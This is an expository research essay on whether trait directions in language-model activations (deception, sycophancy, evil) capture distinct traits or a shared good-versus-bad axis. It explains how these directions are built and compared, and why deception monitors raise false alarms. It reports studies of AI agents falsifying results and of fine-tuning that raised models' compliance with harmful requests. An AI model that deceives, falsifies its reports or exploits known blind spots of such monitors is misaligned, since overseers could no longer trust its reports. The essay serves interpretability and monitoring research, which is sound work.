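# Whether a Language Model's Trait Directions Measure Distinct Traits or One Good-versus-Bad Axis

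## What trait directions are and what it means for them to be distinct

A large language model can flatter, mislead or insult its users, and its text does not always reveal this. Researchers therefore also look at the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Many behavioural traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of those numbers. For example, the further the model's internal state lies along the direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the more sycophantic its answer tends to be. Researchers use these trait directions to monitor models, screen training data and change how models behave. But the person who builds a direction chooses its name, and the construction does not guarantee that the direction measures the named trait and no other.

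Suppose a company monitors its chatbot's answers for deception, using a direction built by comparing lies with honest answers. The monitor catches most of the lies in the company's test set. In use, it also flags answers that quote an insult, describe cruelty to an animal, or truthfully tell a patient that a tumour has spread. These answers deceive no one, but like lies, they are all bad in some sense. The direction may encode that badness as well as deceit, or instead of it.

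The company is invented, but real detectors make similar errors. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on answers that deceived nobody. A probe is a detector that reads a property off the model's internal numbers. The model spoke sarcastically, played a game of "Wrong Answers Only", or recited an actor's line, such as a student's made-up excuse about a grandmother's surgery. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these answers as deceptive. When the model merely translated or paraphrased a lie, the rate stayed below 36%, so false content alone does not explain the higher rates. Gupta and colleagues suggest negative sentiment and villainous personas as possible causes, among others, though their tests did not isolate either.

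A probe sometimes tracks something quite mundane. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model sums such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. Seven of eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful, presumably because it followed the instruction. The eighth completely failed a different test.

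Badness is a more troublesome confound than bracket style, because almost every trait that safety researchers want to detect is bad. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports, for deception and for sycophancy, that the main line of variation among persona directions separates harmless personas from harmful ones. If every detector relied mostly on that contrast, eight monitors labeled for different traits would mostly measure the same thing.

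### Activations, scores and steering

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and a feature as a direction in that space. How far the point lies along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

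In symbols, the projection score of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ on a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert$ is the length of $\mathbf{v}$. The raw score has no natural threshold, so researchers usually judge a detector by how it ranks texts. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random text with the trait scores higher than a random text without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

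Adding a multiple of the same vector to the activations while the model generates text can also change its behaviour, which is called steering. A vector that detects a trait well does not necessarily steer it well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of computing a direction in one 8-billion-parameter model. For deception, logistic regression (a fitted classifier) gave the better detector, and the difference between group averages gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, the reverse was true.

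### The difference-of-means recipe

Most trait directions come from that difference between averages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, adapted from earlier work on persona vectors by Runjin Chen and colleagues. For the trait "evil", it works as follows.

1. The researchers write two opposed instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. For a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, they describe a character instead: "Alex operates with intent to cause harm".
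2. The model answers questions under both instructions, for example what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Moskvoretskii and colleagues crossed 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait.
3. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Only answers that pass the threshold on both scores stay in.
4. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the activations at a chosen layer $l$ over all the tokens that the model generated. They then average over the answers in each group.
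5. They subtract one group's average from the other's.

For a trait $\tau$ the result is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\tau,l} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}_{\tau,l} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}_{\tau,l},$$

with $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ the average under the eliciting instruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ the average under the suppressing one. To steer, they replace the activation at that layer (16 or 20 in their experiments) with

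$$\mathbf{h}'_l = \mathbf{h}_l + c\,\mu_l\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \text{where } \mathbf{u} = \mathbf{v}_{\tau,l} \,/\, \lVert \mathbf{v}_{\tau,l} \rVert.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_l$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{u}$ is the trait direction rescaled to length 1, and $\mu_l$ is the average length of the activations at layer $l$ in the model being steered. The coefficient $c$ is the size of the push as a fraction of that average length, so pushes can be compared between models whose activations differ in scale.

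Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the evil answers average (4, 3) while the harmless ones average (1, −1). The direction is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A new text with activation (2, 1) scores (3·2 + 4·1)/5 = 2. If activations have an average length of 10 and $c$ is 0.2, steering adds 0.2·10 = 2 units along the direction, or (1.2, 1.6), which raises the score from 2 to 4.

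The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of answers have in common and keeps everything that differs between them on average. Besides being evil, the evil answers are harsher in tone than the harmless ones, describe wrongdoing, and may comply with an instruction that the model would ordinarily refuse. The judge's filter confirms that the trait is present in one group, but not that it is the only difference between the groups.

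### Convergent, discriminant and incremental validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with questionnaires. People who score high on a depression scale often score high on an anxiety scale too, partly because the two conditions often occur together and partly because both scales also measure general distress. To treat the right condition, a clinic needs to know how much of a score reflects each condition.

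Convergent validity means that different measures of the same trait agree. For example, a depression questionnaire should give high scores to people whom an interviewer independently judges depressed. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not merely track a different trait. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses both concepts and describes a test of whether a measure predicts outcomes related to its own construct better than outcomes related to another. Incremental validity means that a measure predicts something that an existing measure does not. If a clinic already has a general distress score, for example, the depression questionnaire has incremental validity only if adding it improves predictions of an outcome such as relapse into depression.

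To count as measuring a distinct trait, a deception direction derived from role-played lies should agree with one derived from labelled natural conversations. It should also separate deceit from honest cruelty and detect lies better than a plain good-versus-bad score does.

Trochim, in *Convergent & Discriminant Validity*, says there is no fixed cut-off for how high agreement must be or how low overlap must be. The only rule is that measures of the same construct should correlate more highly with each other than with measures of different constructs. The multitrait-multimethod matrix shows both comparisons in one table. Trochim also warns that even a perfect pattern of correlations shows only that the measures converge on something, which may not be the construct they are labeled as measuring. This warning applies fully to measures taken from activations. Discriminant validity does not require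 zero correlation. Deception and manipulation often go together, so sound measures of the two should correlate.

### Overlap in angle, in scores and in behaviour

Saying that two traits "overlap" inside a model can mean three different things, each requiring its own evidence: that their directions are close in angle, that their scores rise and fall together over a set of texts, or that the behaviours themselves occur together.

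The angle between two directions depends only on the two vectors, and is usually measured by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) built directions for several moral foundations, the broad categories into which psychologists sort moral concerns. It found an average cosine of 0.26 between them, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions were far from identical but shared something. The cosine can also depend heavily on the layer, so two traits may look nearly identical at one depth and distinct at another. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25.

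The correlation of scores depends on the texts as well. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of texts (a table of how their entries vary together), the scores on two directions of length 1 have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_a, s_b) = \mathbf{v}_a^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}_b.$$

Two directions at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of zero, but their scores rise and fall together if friendly texts have activations near (−2, −2) and hostile texts near (2, 2). Conversely, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, but on texts whose activations run in a line from (−3, 4) to (3, −4), the first score rises from −3 to 3 while the second stays at zero. A correlation between two detectors may therefore depend more on the test texts than on the detectors.

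Two behaviours can coincide in a dataset regardless of the model. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio reused, a reply counts as sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false claim and as candid when it states the truth. The candid replies include honest agreements, so a detector of agreement alone would fail. But a detector of falsehood would label every example correctly, because every sycophantic reply is false and every candid reply is true.

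The angle between two vectors also does not necessarily predict how similar their steering effects are. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for "risk calibration" and "tool-use eagerness" at the same layer of a model acting as an agent. Their cosine was −0.017, but both made the agent ask its user fewer questions, by 0.51 and 0.60 standard deviations. The similarity is partly superficial, because the risk vector mostly stopped the agent from acting. With that vector, 70% of scenarios contained no tool call, compared with 38% without steering.

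### Bad in tone, bad in morals, or unwanted by the model

"Good versus bad" is ambiguous too. The doctor's honesty is good in one sense, and the news is bad in another. Researchers use the word "valence", and they mean at least three things by it.

The most common sense of "good versus bad" is emotional tone. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) defines valence as the positive or negative emotional charge of an input. By this definition, a letter of condolence is negative and a swindler's cheerful letter is positive. Tone may not form a single axis at a single depth, because *Negative Before Positive* (2026) traced negative valence to early layers and positive valence to middle and late ones.

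Moral worth is a different trait, and the swindler's letter has less of it than the condolences. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built a morality direction from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones, then confirmed that the direction's scores correlated with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios. It also examines how some models mix moral good with grammatical and economic good.

The remaining meaning is what the model, or the persona it is playing, prefers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, and fitted a direction that predicts those utilities. In the default assistant persona of Gemma-3-27B, harmful tasks scored 4.52 below matched benign ones. When the model was told to play an evil persona, they scored 1.15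 above, although the moral worth of the tasks had not changed. A harm monitor that tracked what the model disfavours would therefore miss harmful tasks when the model plays an evil persona, which is a situation the monitor is meant to catch.

A model may still use some of the same internal processing for these meanings. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found one axis in a 14-billion-parameter model whose scores correlated with those of two other axes, at 0.964 for the pleasantness of words and 0.995 for the truth of simple statements about the alphabet. Both correlations are between scores on particular items, which is weaker evidence than a shared direction, as the toy example shows. Their steering experiments are stronger evidence, because pushing the model along the axis changed both its sentiment judgments and its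 factual answers.

### What depends on the answer

False alarms are the most immediate problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979 on records of AI agents at work. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. If a probe also responds to insults or bad news, its false-alarm rate on such material can be far higher than on neutral turns, and raising the threshold to compensate makes it miss even more real cases.

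*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) treats persona vectors as evidence of what training has cultivated in a model, but that inference depends on each vector measuring the trait it is named after. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona directions, each with a perfect AUROC on held-out examples, to compare two sets of training texts that implant the same seven false facts in different ways. One set scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts and on dishonesty for four, but tended to score lower on evil and callousness. A single good-versus-bad axis would be unlikely to produce that split, so the result is evidence that the directions are at least partly distinct. However, the paper calls sycophancy the hardest of these signals to interpret as misalignment, and an auditor could not conclude from the sycophancy scores alone that the data teaches sycophancy.

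Steering can change more than the developer intended. The side effect can be small, as in *PERSONA* (2026), where steering a model towards "nervous" also raised "careless" by about 18% of the main effect. It can also outweigh the intended change. Yap found that all five of his vectors, including those for autonomy, persistence and deference, mainly changed a single disposition to act alone or defer to the user. A developer who increases "tool-use eagerness" to get more web searches also gets an agent that consults its user less.

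## Measuring how far trait directions overlap

Most reports of overlapping trait directions give a cosine. To interpret a cosine of 0.5 between a model's deception and sycophancy directions, a reader also needs to know how large a cosine would occur by chance, and whether the cosine is related to how detectors that use these directions behave.

### Cosine, score correlation and whitening

For two directions $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ of length 1, the cosine is $\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\mathbf{w}_2$. The correlation of their projection scores is the covariance of the scores divided by their two standard deviations:

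$$\rho = \frac{\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_1}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is again the covariance matrix of the activations.

The directions $\mathbf{w}_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\mathbf{w}_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Suppose the first number in the activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. The covariance of the scores is then (100 − 1)/2 = 49.5 and each score has a variance of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, so their correlation is 49.5/50.5, or 0.98. Both scores depend mostly on the first number because its standard deviation is ten times that of the second. Monitors using these two directions would raise nearly all their alarms on the same texts, which a developer who checked only the cosine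 would miss.

Another option is to whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) describes one common recipe: subtract the mean, find the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, divide by the standard deviation along each, and rotate back. Dividing each entry of the activation by its own standard deviation is not enough, because, as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) points out, the entries remain correlated with one another. For two difference-of-means directions, the cosine after whitening is

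$$\cos_w = \frac{\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}_2}{\sqrt{\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}_1}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{v}_2^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}_2}}.$$

In the example this comes to −0.98. Each direction shifts both numbers by 0.71, up or down. That shift is only 0.07 standard deviations for the first number but 0.71 for the second, where the two directions have opposite signs. The two trait directions are therefore almost opposite relative to the normal spread of activations.

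The same pair of directions has a cosine of 0, a score correlation of 0.98 and a whitened cosine of −0.98, and all three are correct. For someone running monitors, the score correlation matters most, provided that $\Sigma$ comes from the kind of text the monitors will read. The whitened cosine compares how two traits change the activations. However, "cosine after whitening" can also refer to the cosine between two detectors' weight vectors. When the activations are whitened, the weights must undergo the inverse transformation to keep the scores the same, so their cosine is exactly the score correlation. Anyone reporting a whitened cosine should specify which of the two they computed.

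Raw cosines can also change while a network's outputs stay the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that this happens when one stretches or skews a layer's activations and applies the inverse change to the next layer's weights. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, this changed the cosines between activations by 0.13 on average and left every prediction unchanged. A transformer has less of this freedom because it normalises the size of its activations before each layer processes them. Normalisation is compatible with rotations, which preserve cosines, but not with arbitrary stretching. This theoretical objection to the raw cosine is therefore weaker for language models, but it is still a reason not to read much into a small difference between two raw cosines.

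Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used the whitened cosine to compare a direction for refusing harmful requests with one for correct reasoning in two Qwen2.5 models. Its average magnitude was only about 0.13, but it was negative at every layer from the tenth onwards in the 3-billion-parameter model and from the fourth onwards in the 7-billion-parameter one. They then fine-tuned both models on harmless reasoning texts. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 13% to 25% in the larger model and from 10% to 20% in the smaller one. The larger model's activations moved away from refusal at all the layers that the researchers had linked to the decision to refuse, while the smaller model's moved towards refusal at some of those layers and away from it at others. A modest overlap may therefore matter in practice,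 but it does not explain both models' results in the same way.

### How much overlap chance produces

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1 and so average $1/d$. For $d$ = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that for models of about this width, any cosine beyond ±0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero.

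This is a very low bar because it assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, whereas activations vary mostly within a small part of the space. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, counted about 60 dimensions with appreciable variance in the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used only 200 prompts, which cannot span more than 200 dimensions, so the true number may be higher. But if it is 60, the cosine between two random directions in that smaller space has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.13, eight times the nominal floor.

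A safer baseline comes from shuffling the trait labels among the texts, rebuilding both directions, and repeating this many times to see what cosines arise by chance. This also reveals a problem with a common design, in which every trait direction subtracts the average of the same neutral texts. If the deceptive, sycophantic and neutral texts are three equal random samples from one pool, each direction is pure sampling error. Half of that error comes from the neutral average, which both directions share, so their expected cosine is about 0.5.

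### Correcting for unreliable directions

Sampling error usually makes trait directions look more distinct than they are. Each estimated direction is the true direction plus an error, $\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{e}$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors tend to be nearly at right angles to each other and to the true directions. They lengthen the estimates while adding almost no overlap, so the observed cosine is too small, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

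To measure it, researchers split the texts for one trait into two random halves, build a direction from each, and take the cosine between the two. This is the split-half reliability $r$. If the errors are independent, then

$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}.$$

For example, if two directions have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 and an observed cosine of 0.55, the corrected cosine is 0.55/√0.48, or about 0.79. The correction raises the estimated overlap from moderate to strong.

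The reliabilities must belong to the same vectors as the cosine. A direction built from all the texts is more reliable than one built from half of them. With $k$ times as much data, reliability rises from $r$ to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

If the reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 were computed from halves of the data but the observed cosine of 0.55 came from the full set, the correct reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.75, and the corrected cosine is 0.67 rather than 0.79.

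Reliabilities this low occur in practice. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), most split-half cosines were at least 0.91, but in two of the three models, those for emotion and spatial directions built from images were between 0.45 and 0.84.

The correction fails when the errors are not independent, as with the shared neutral texts. The shared error inflates the observed cosine, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further. Taking one trait's direction from one half of the texts and the other trait's from the other half avoids this. The correction also becomes imprecise when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. Nguyen and colleagues applied the correction to correlations between steering effects and got values consistent with 1, but one of the two estimates was too noisy to support much more than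 that.

Even a very reliable direction may describe individual texts poorly, because an average over thousands of scattered differences can be stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks the average cosine between the direction and each matched pair's activation difference. A low value means the examples do not share one direction, even if the two halves agree well.

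### A thousand directions built from stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements in *From Stories to Features*. They built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as truthfulness and lying, or compassion and cruelty. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story has a counterpart with the same setup and characters that shows the opposite trait. Each direction is again a difference of means, here between the two sides of a pair.

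With only 8 stories per side, the directions separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, built from different sets of 8 stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. At this sample size, two traits with a measured cosine of 0.45 could therefore have identical true directions. A good AUROC is thus no evidence that a direction is stable enough to compare with others. With 128 stories per side, the cosine between directions for the same concept rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, as the formula for $r_k$ predicts for sixteen times as much data.

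Directions needed more stories to stabilize when the stories for the two opposing concepts used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in every model. There is therefore particular reason to doubt a deception direction built from a few dozen examples.

Scherbakov and colleagues also checked what happens when something other than the sample of stories changes.

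| What differs between two versions of a direction | Typical cosine between them |
|---|---|
| Only the sample of stories (500 per side) | 0.994–0.995 |
| The prompt format around each story | 0.897–0.983 |
| The language of the stories | 0.947–0.959 |
| The genre of the stories | 0.914–0.920 |
| The model that wrote the stories | 0.865–0.873 |

Sampling error cannot explain the last row, since each writer model supplied 500 stories per side. Part of every direction reflects how the writer model depicts the trait. Directions from one writer's stories still classified the other's with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, so this hardly affected detection. Changing the prompt format most affected concepts about how an answer is presented, such as verbosity, and least affected concepts such as comforting versus tormenting.

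The researchers then tested whether each concept's direction differed from its nearest neighbour by more than sampling error alone would produce. In Qwen3-8B, the nearest neighbours of warmth versus coldness included empathy versus indifference, at a cosine of 0.943, and care versus harm, at 0.850. The test used separate halves of the stories so that shared error could not make neighbours look more alike. For every concept in all three models tested, the distance to the nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the distance expected from sampling error.

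So the warmth and empathy directions differ by more than noise, but they still overlap heavily. Their cosine is 0.943, which means that 89% of the squared length of one lies along the other. This is higher than the typical cosine of 0.87 between two directions for the same concept when different models write the stories. A researcher who took warmth from one writer and empathy from another might therefore be unable to tell which differences came from the concepts rather than from the writers.

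The set has far fewer effective dimensions than concepts. The researchers computed an effective number of dimensions, which would be 1,036 if all the directions were at right angles and 1 if they were all parallel. It was 10.3 for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 830 for random directions. This implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31 between two concepts, twenty times the level for random directions. Still, it took 46 dimensions to cover 90% of the variation, many more than the one dimension of a good-versus-bad axis.

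Scherbakov and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, without centring, on the concept directions. The largest dimension, which they call valence, carried between 23% and 25% of the total squared length in each of the three models. Concepts such as earning versus breaking trust and collaboration versus sabotage lie at its ends, which suggests that it reflects moral worth at least as much as emotional tone. As an outside check, they built a direction from five-star and one-star product reviews. The average of all the concept directions closely follows the valence dimension, but its cosine with the review direction was only about 0.3.

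The pattern of cosines was very similar across models. For a typical concept, the ranking of its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts had a correlation of 0.987 between two models. The overlap is therefore not peculiar to one model, but it could come from the stories, since all the models were given the same ones. If the writer models tend to make manipulative characters cold and cruel as well, the overlap will appear in every model given those stories.

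### Overlap that comes from shared speakers

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured how much such shared material can contribute to the similarity between directions. The study built directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at once. Each direction is a difference of means between recordings with that emotion and neutral ones. The same ten speakers made all the recordings. When Kuli built each direction from five speakers and compared it with directions built from the other five, about a third of the similarity between emotions disappeared. Kuli attributes that third to the shared voices.

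Splitting the speakers removes the overlap due to voices, but the remaining overlap was still large. Across separate groups of speakers, anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Both directions were barely more similar to themselves than to surprise, so little of either is specific to its emotion. If surprise is about as reliable as anger, correcting for attenuation gives a cosine between them of 0.60/0.65, or 0.92. Sadness was more distinct, with a cosine with itself 0.58 higher than with any other emotion.

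The steering results followed the same pattern. When Kuli steered Moshi towards sadness, an emotion classifier gave the speech a higher sadness score than it gave real sad recordings. Speech steered towards anger got only a quarter of the anger score that real angry recordings got, and the classifier rated it as more happy than angry.

In text, a shared topic might be the counterpart of a shared speaker. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) planted a topic direction in the data and made the mix of topics differ between classes. One existing method produced a steering vector with a cosine of 0.849 to the planted direction. The paper's own method, which filters out directions along which the other classes vary more than the target class, reduced the cosine to 0.071. If two trait directions were both as close to the same topic direction as the existing method's vector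 was, they would look alike whatever the traits were.

### Logical validity and plausibility

Control concepts help show whether an overlap is specific to two traits or common to everything built the same way. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used them to study the familiar human error of accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true. The study used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but implausible because the conclusion is false.

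The models made the error too. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions. The validity and plausibility directions were also similar, with cosines of 0.48 to 0.64 across two models and two styles of prompt. Two control directions had cosines with the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. One was for whether one term is a broader category than another, built from the same words, and the other was for harmless versus harmful requests. The overlap therefore does not come merely from shared vocabulary or from each task having two possible answers.

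One weakness in the design is that the researchers sorted the arguments by the model's own verdict instead of the correct one. From the accuracies they report, about 70% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, against 35% of those it called invalid, so any difference of means between these groups will partly reflect plausibility. This imbalance probably does not explain the whole overlap. When the model reasoned step by step, the imbalance shrank to about 56% against 45%, yet across all the models the cosines did not differ significantly between the two prompt styles.

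Bertolazzi and colleagues also connected the overlap to behaviour. Adding the plausibility direction flipped many judgments of validity, and vice versa. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, plausibility tended to bias validity judgments more when the cosine between the two directions was higher. But step-by-step reasoning cut this bias in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.10, where 1 means plausibility fully decides the verdict, without a comparable fall in the cosines.

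### Why neither a high nor a low cosine settles the matter

Two directions with a high cosine may still differ in a small but usable way. Moshi's directions for anger, happiness and surprise are nearly interchangeable, yet a classifier trained on its activations identified the correct emotion 66% to 68% of the time at the two deeper steered layers, compared with 33% by guessing. The activations contained information that distinguishes the three emotions, but the difference of means mostly failed to isolate it.

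A low cosine is no safer. Let $\mathbf{J}$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the activation changes the model's logits, the scores from which it picks the next token. Steering with $\mathbf{v}$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the logits by about $\alpha\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}$. If some vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ has no effect, so that $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, then

$$\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0) = \mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}.$$

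If pushing the model along $\mathbf{v}_0$ doesn't change its behaviour, one can add any amount of $\mathbf{v}_0$ to a steering vector, and so turn it almost as far as one likes, without changing its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that one cannot identify a steering vector from behaviour alone. Their argument holds for small pushes, and only if directions like $\mathbf{v}_0$ exist.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. For five traits in two models, they compared the usual difference of means with the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on classifier scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But two vectors can have similar effects because neither has much effect. The researchers also found that adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the logits less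 than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio of the two changes was 0.67 to 0.73. However, the random vector is about √2 times as far from the steering vector as the sum is, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even if no direction were inert. The ratios for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat better evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a stronger case, because their steering had a clear effect. They planted a hint in each question and steered the model to mention the hint in its reasoning. They built the steering vector in four ways, two using differences of means and two using optimisation to make chosen sentences more likely. On a general-knowledge test, all four raised the rate at which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. They measured the cosines on a harder science test, where the gains were smaller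 but again similar across methods. The cosines between the optimised vectors and the differences of means were at most 0.04 in size. Researchers usually take cosines this small to mean that directions are unrelated, so someone who had given these vectors different names could have reported two distinct traits.

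## Extracting the shared component and sizing it

A cosine compares two trait directions, so six traits give 15 cosines. If most of these are moderate, all six directions may share one component, or several components may each link a few of them. To tell which, researchers split each direction into a shared component and a specific one, and measure how large the shared one is.

### Three ways to obtain the shared component

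Let $\mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_K$ be the trait directions, each rescaled to length 1. The simplest candidate for the shared component is their mean, $\mathbf{m}$. If $\mathbf{g}$ is $\mathbf{m}$ rescaled to length 1, each direction splits into

$$\mathbf{u}_i = (\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}_i,$$

where the specific component $\mathbf{s}_i$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{g}$.

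The length of the mean depends only on the number of traits and on $r$, the average cosine between pairs. The sum of the $K$ directions has a squared length of $K + K(K-1)r$, and dividing by $K^2$ gives

$$\lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

If all pairs are equally similar, this is also the fraction of the directions' squared length that lies along $\mathbf{g}$. For six traits with pairwise cosines of 0.5, it is 3.5/6, or 58%.

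Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis that captures the most total squared length. The fraction captured is the largest eigenvalue of the table of cosines, $\mathbf{C}$, divided by $K$. When all the directions are equally similar to each other, PCA gives the same axis as the mean and the same 58%. When the cosines are unequal, the mean weights every trait equally, whereas the first principal component leans towards the largest group of similar traits.

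Both methods overstate what the traits have in common, because each trait contributes to the axis with which it is then compared. Six directions at right angles have nothing in common, yet a sixth of their squared length lies along their mean. A factor model avoids this by giving each trait a remainder of its own:

$$\mathbf{C} \approx \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}^{\top} + \boldsymbol{\Psi}.$$

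*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) fits this model to correlations between behaviours across many language models. The loadings in $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ measure how strongly each trait depends on each factor, and the diagonal matrix $\boldsymbol{\Psi}$ holds the part unique to each trait. With a single general factor, the cosine between two traits is the product of their loadings. If every pair of six traits has a cosine of 0.5, each trait has a loading of √0.5, so the general factor accounts for 50% of each trait.

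A simpler remedy is to compare each trait with the mean of the other five. This gives a slightly low figure because that mean also contains those five traits' specific components.

| Method | Shared fraction, six traits at cosine 0.5 | Six traits at cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean direction or first principal component | 58% | 17% |
| One general factor | 50% | 0% |
| Mean of the other five traits | 42% | 0% |

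As the number of traits grows, all three estimates approach the average cosine.

Removing $\mathbf{g}$ forces the specific components to add up to zero. If $K$ traits are equally similar, each pair of their specific components therefore has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.2 for six traits. A negative cosine of this size is not evidence that the model treats deceit and cruelty as opposites.

A researcher with only one direction per trait also cannot separate what is specific to the trait from sampling error. Several directions per trait, built by different elicitation methods, would make it possible to fit a bifactor model. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes such a model for AI benchmarks, in which every test item depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, and all the factors are uncorrelated. The paper describes this assumption as doubtful for real capabilities, and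 it is doubtful for traits too, because deception and manipulation probably share more than general badness.

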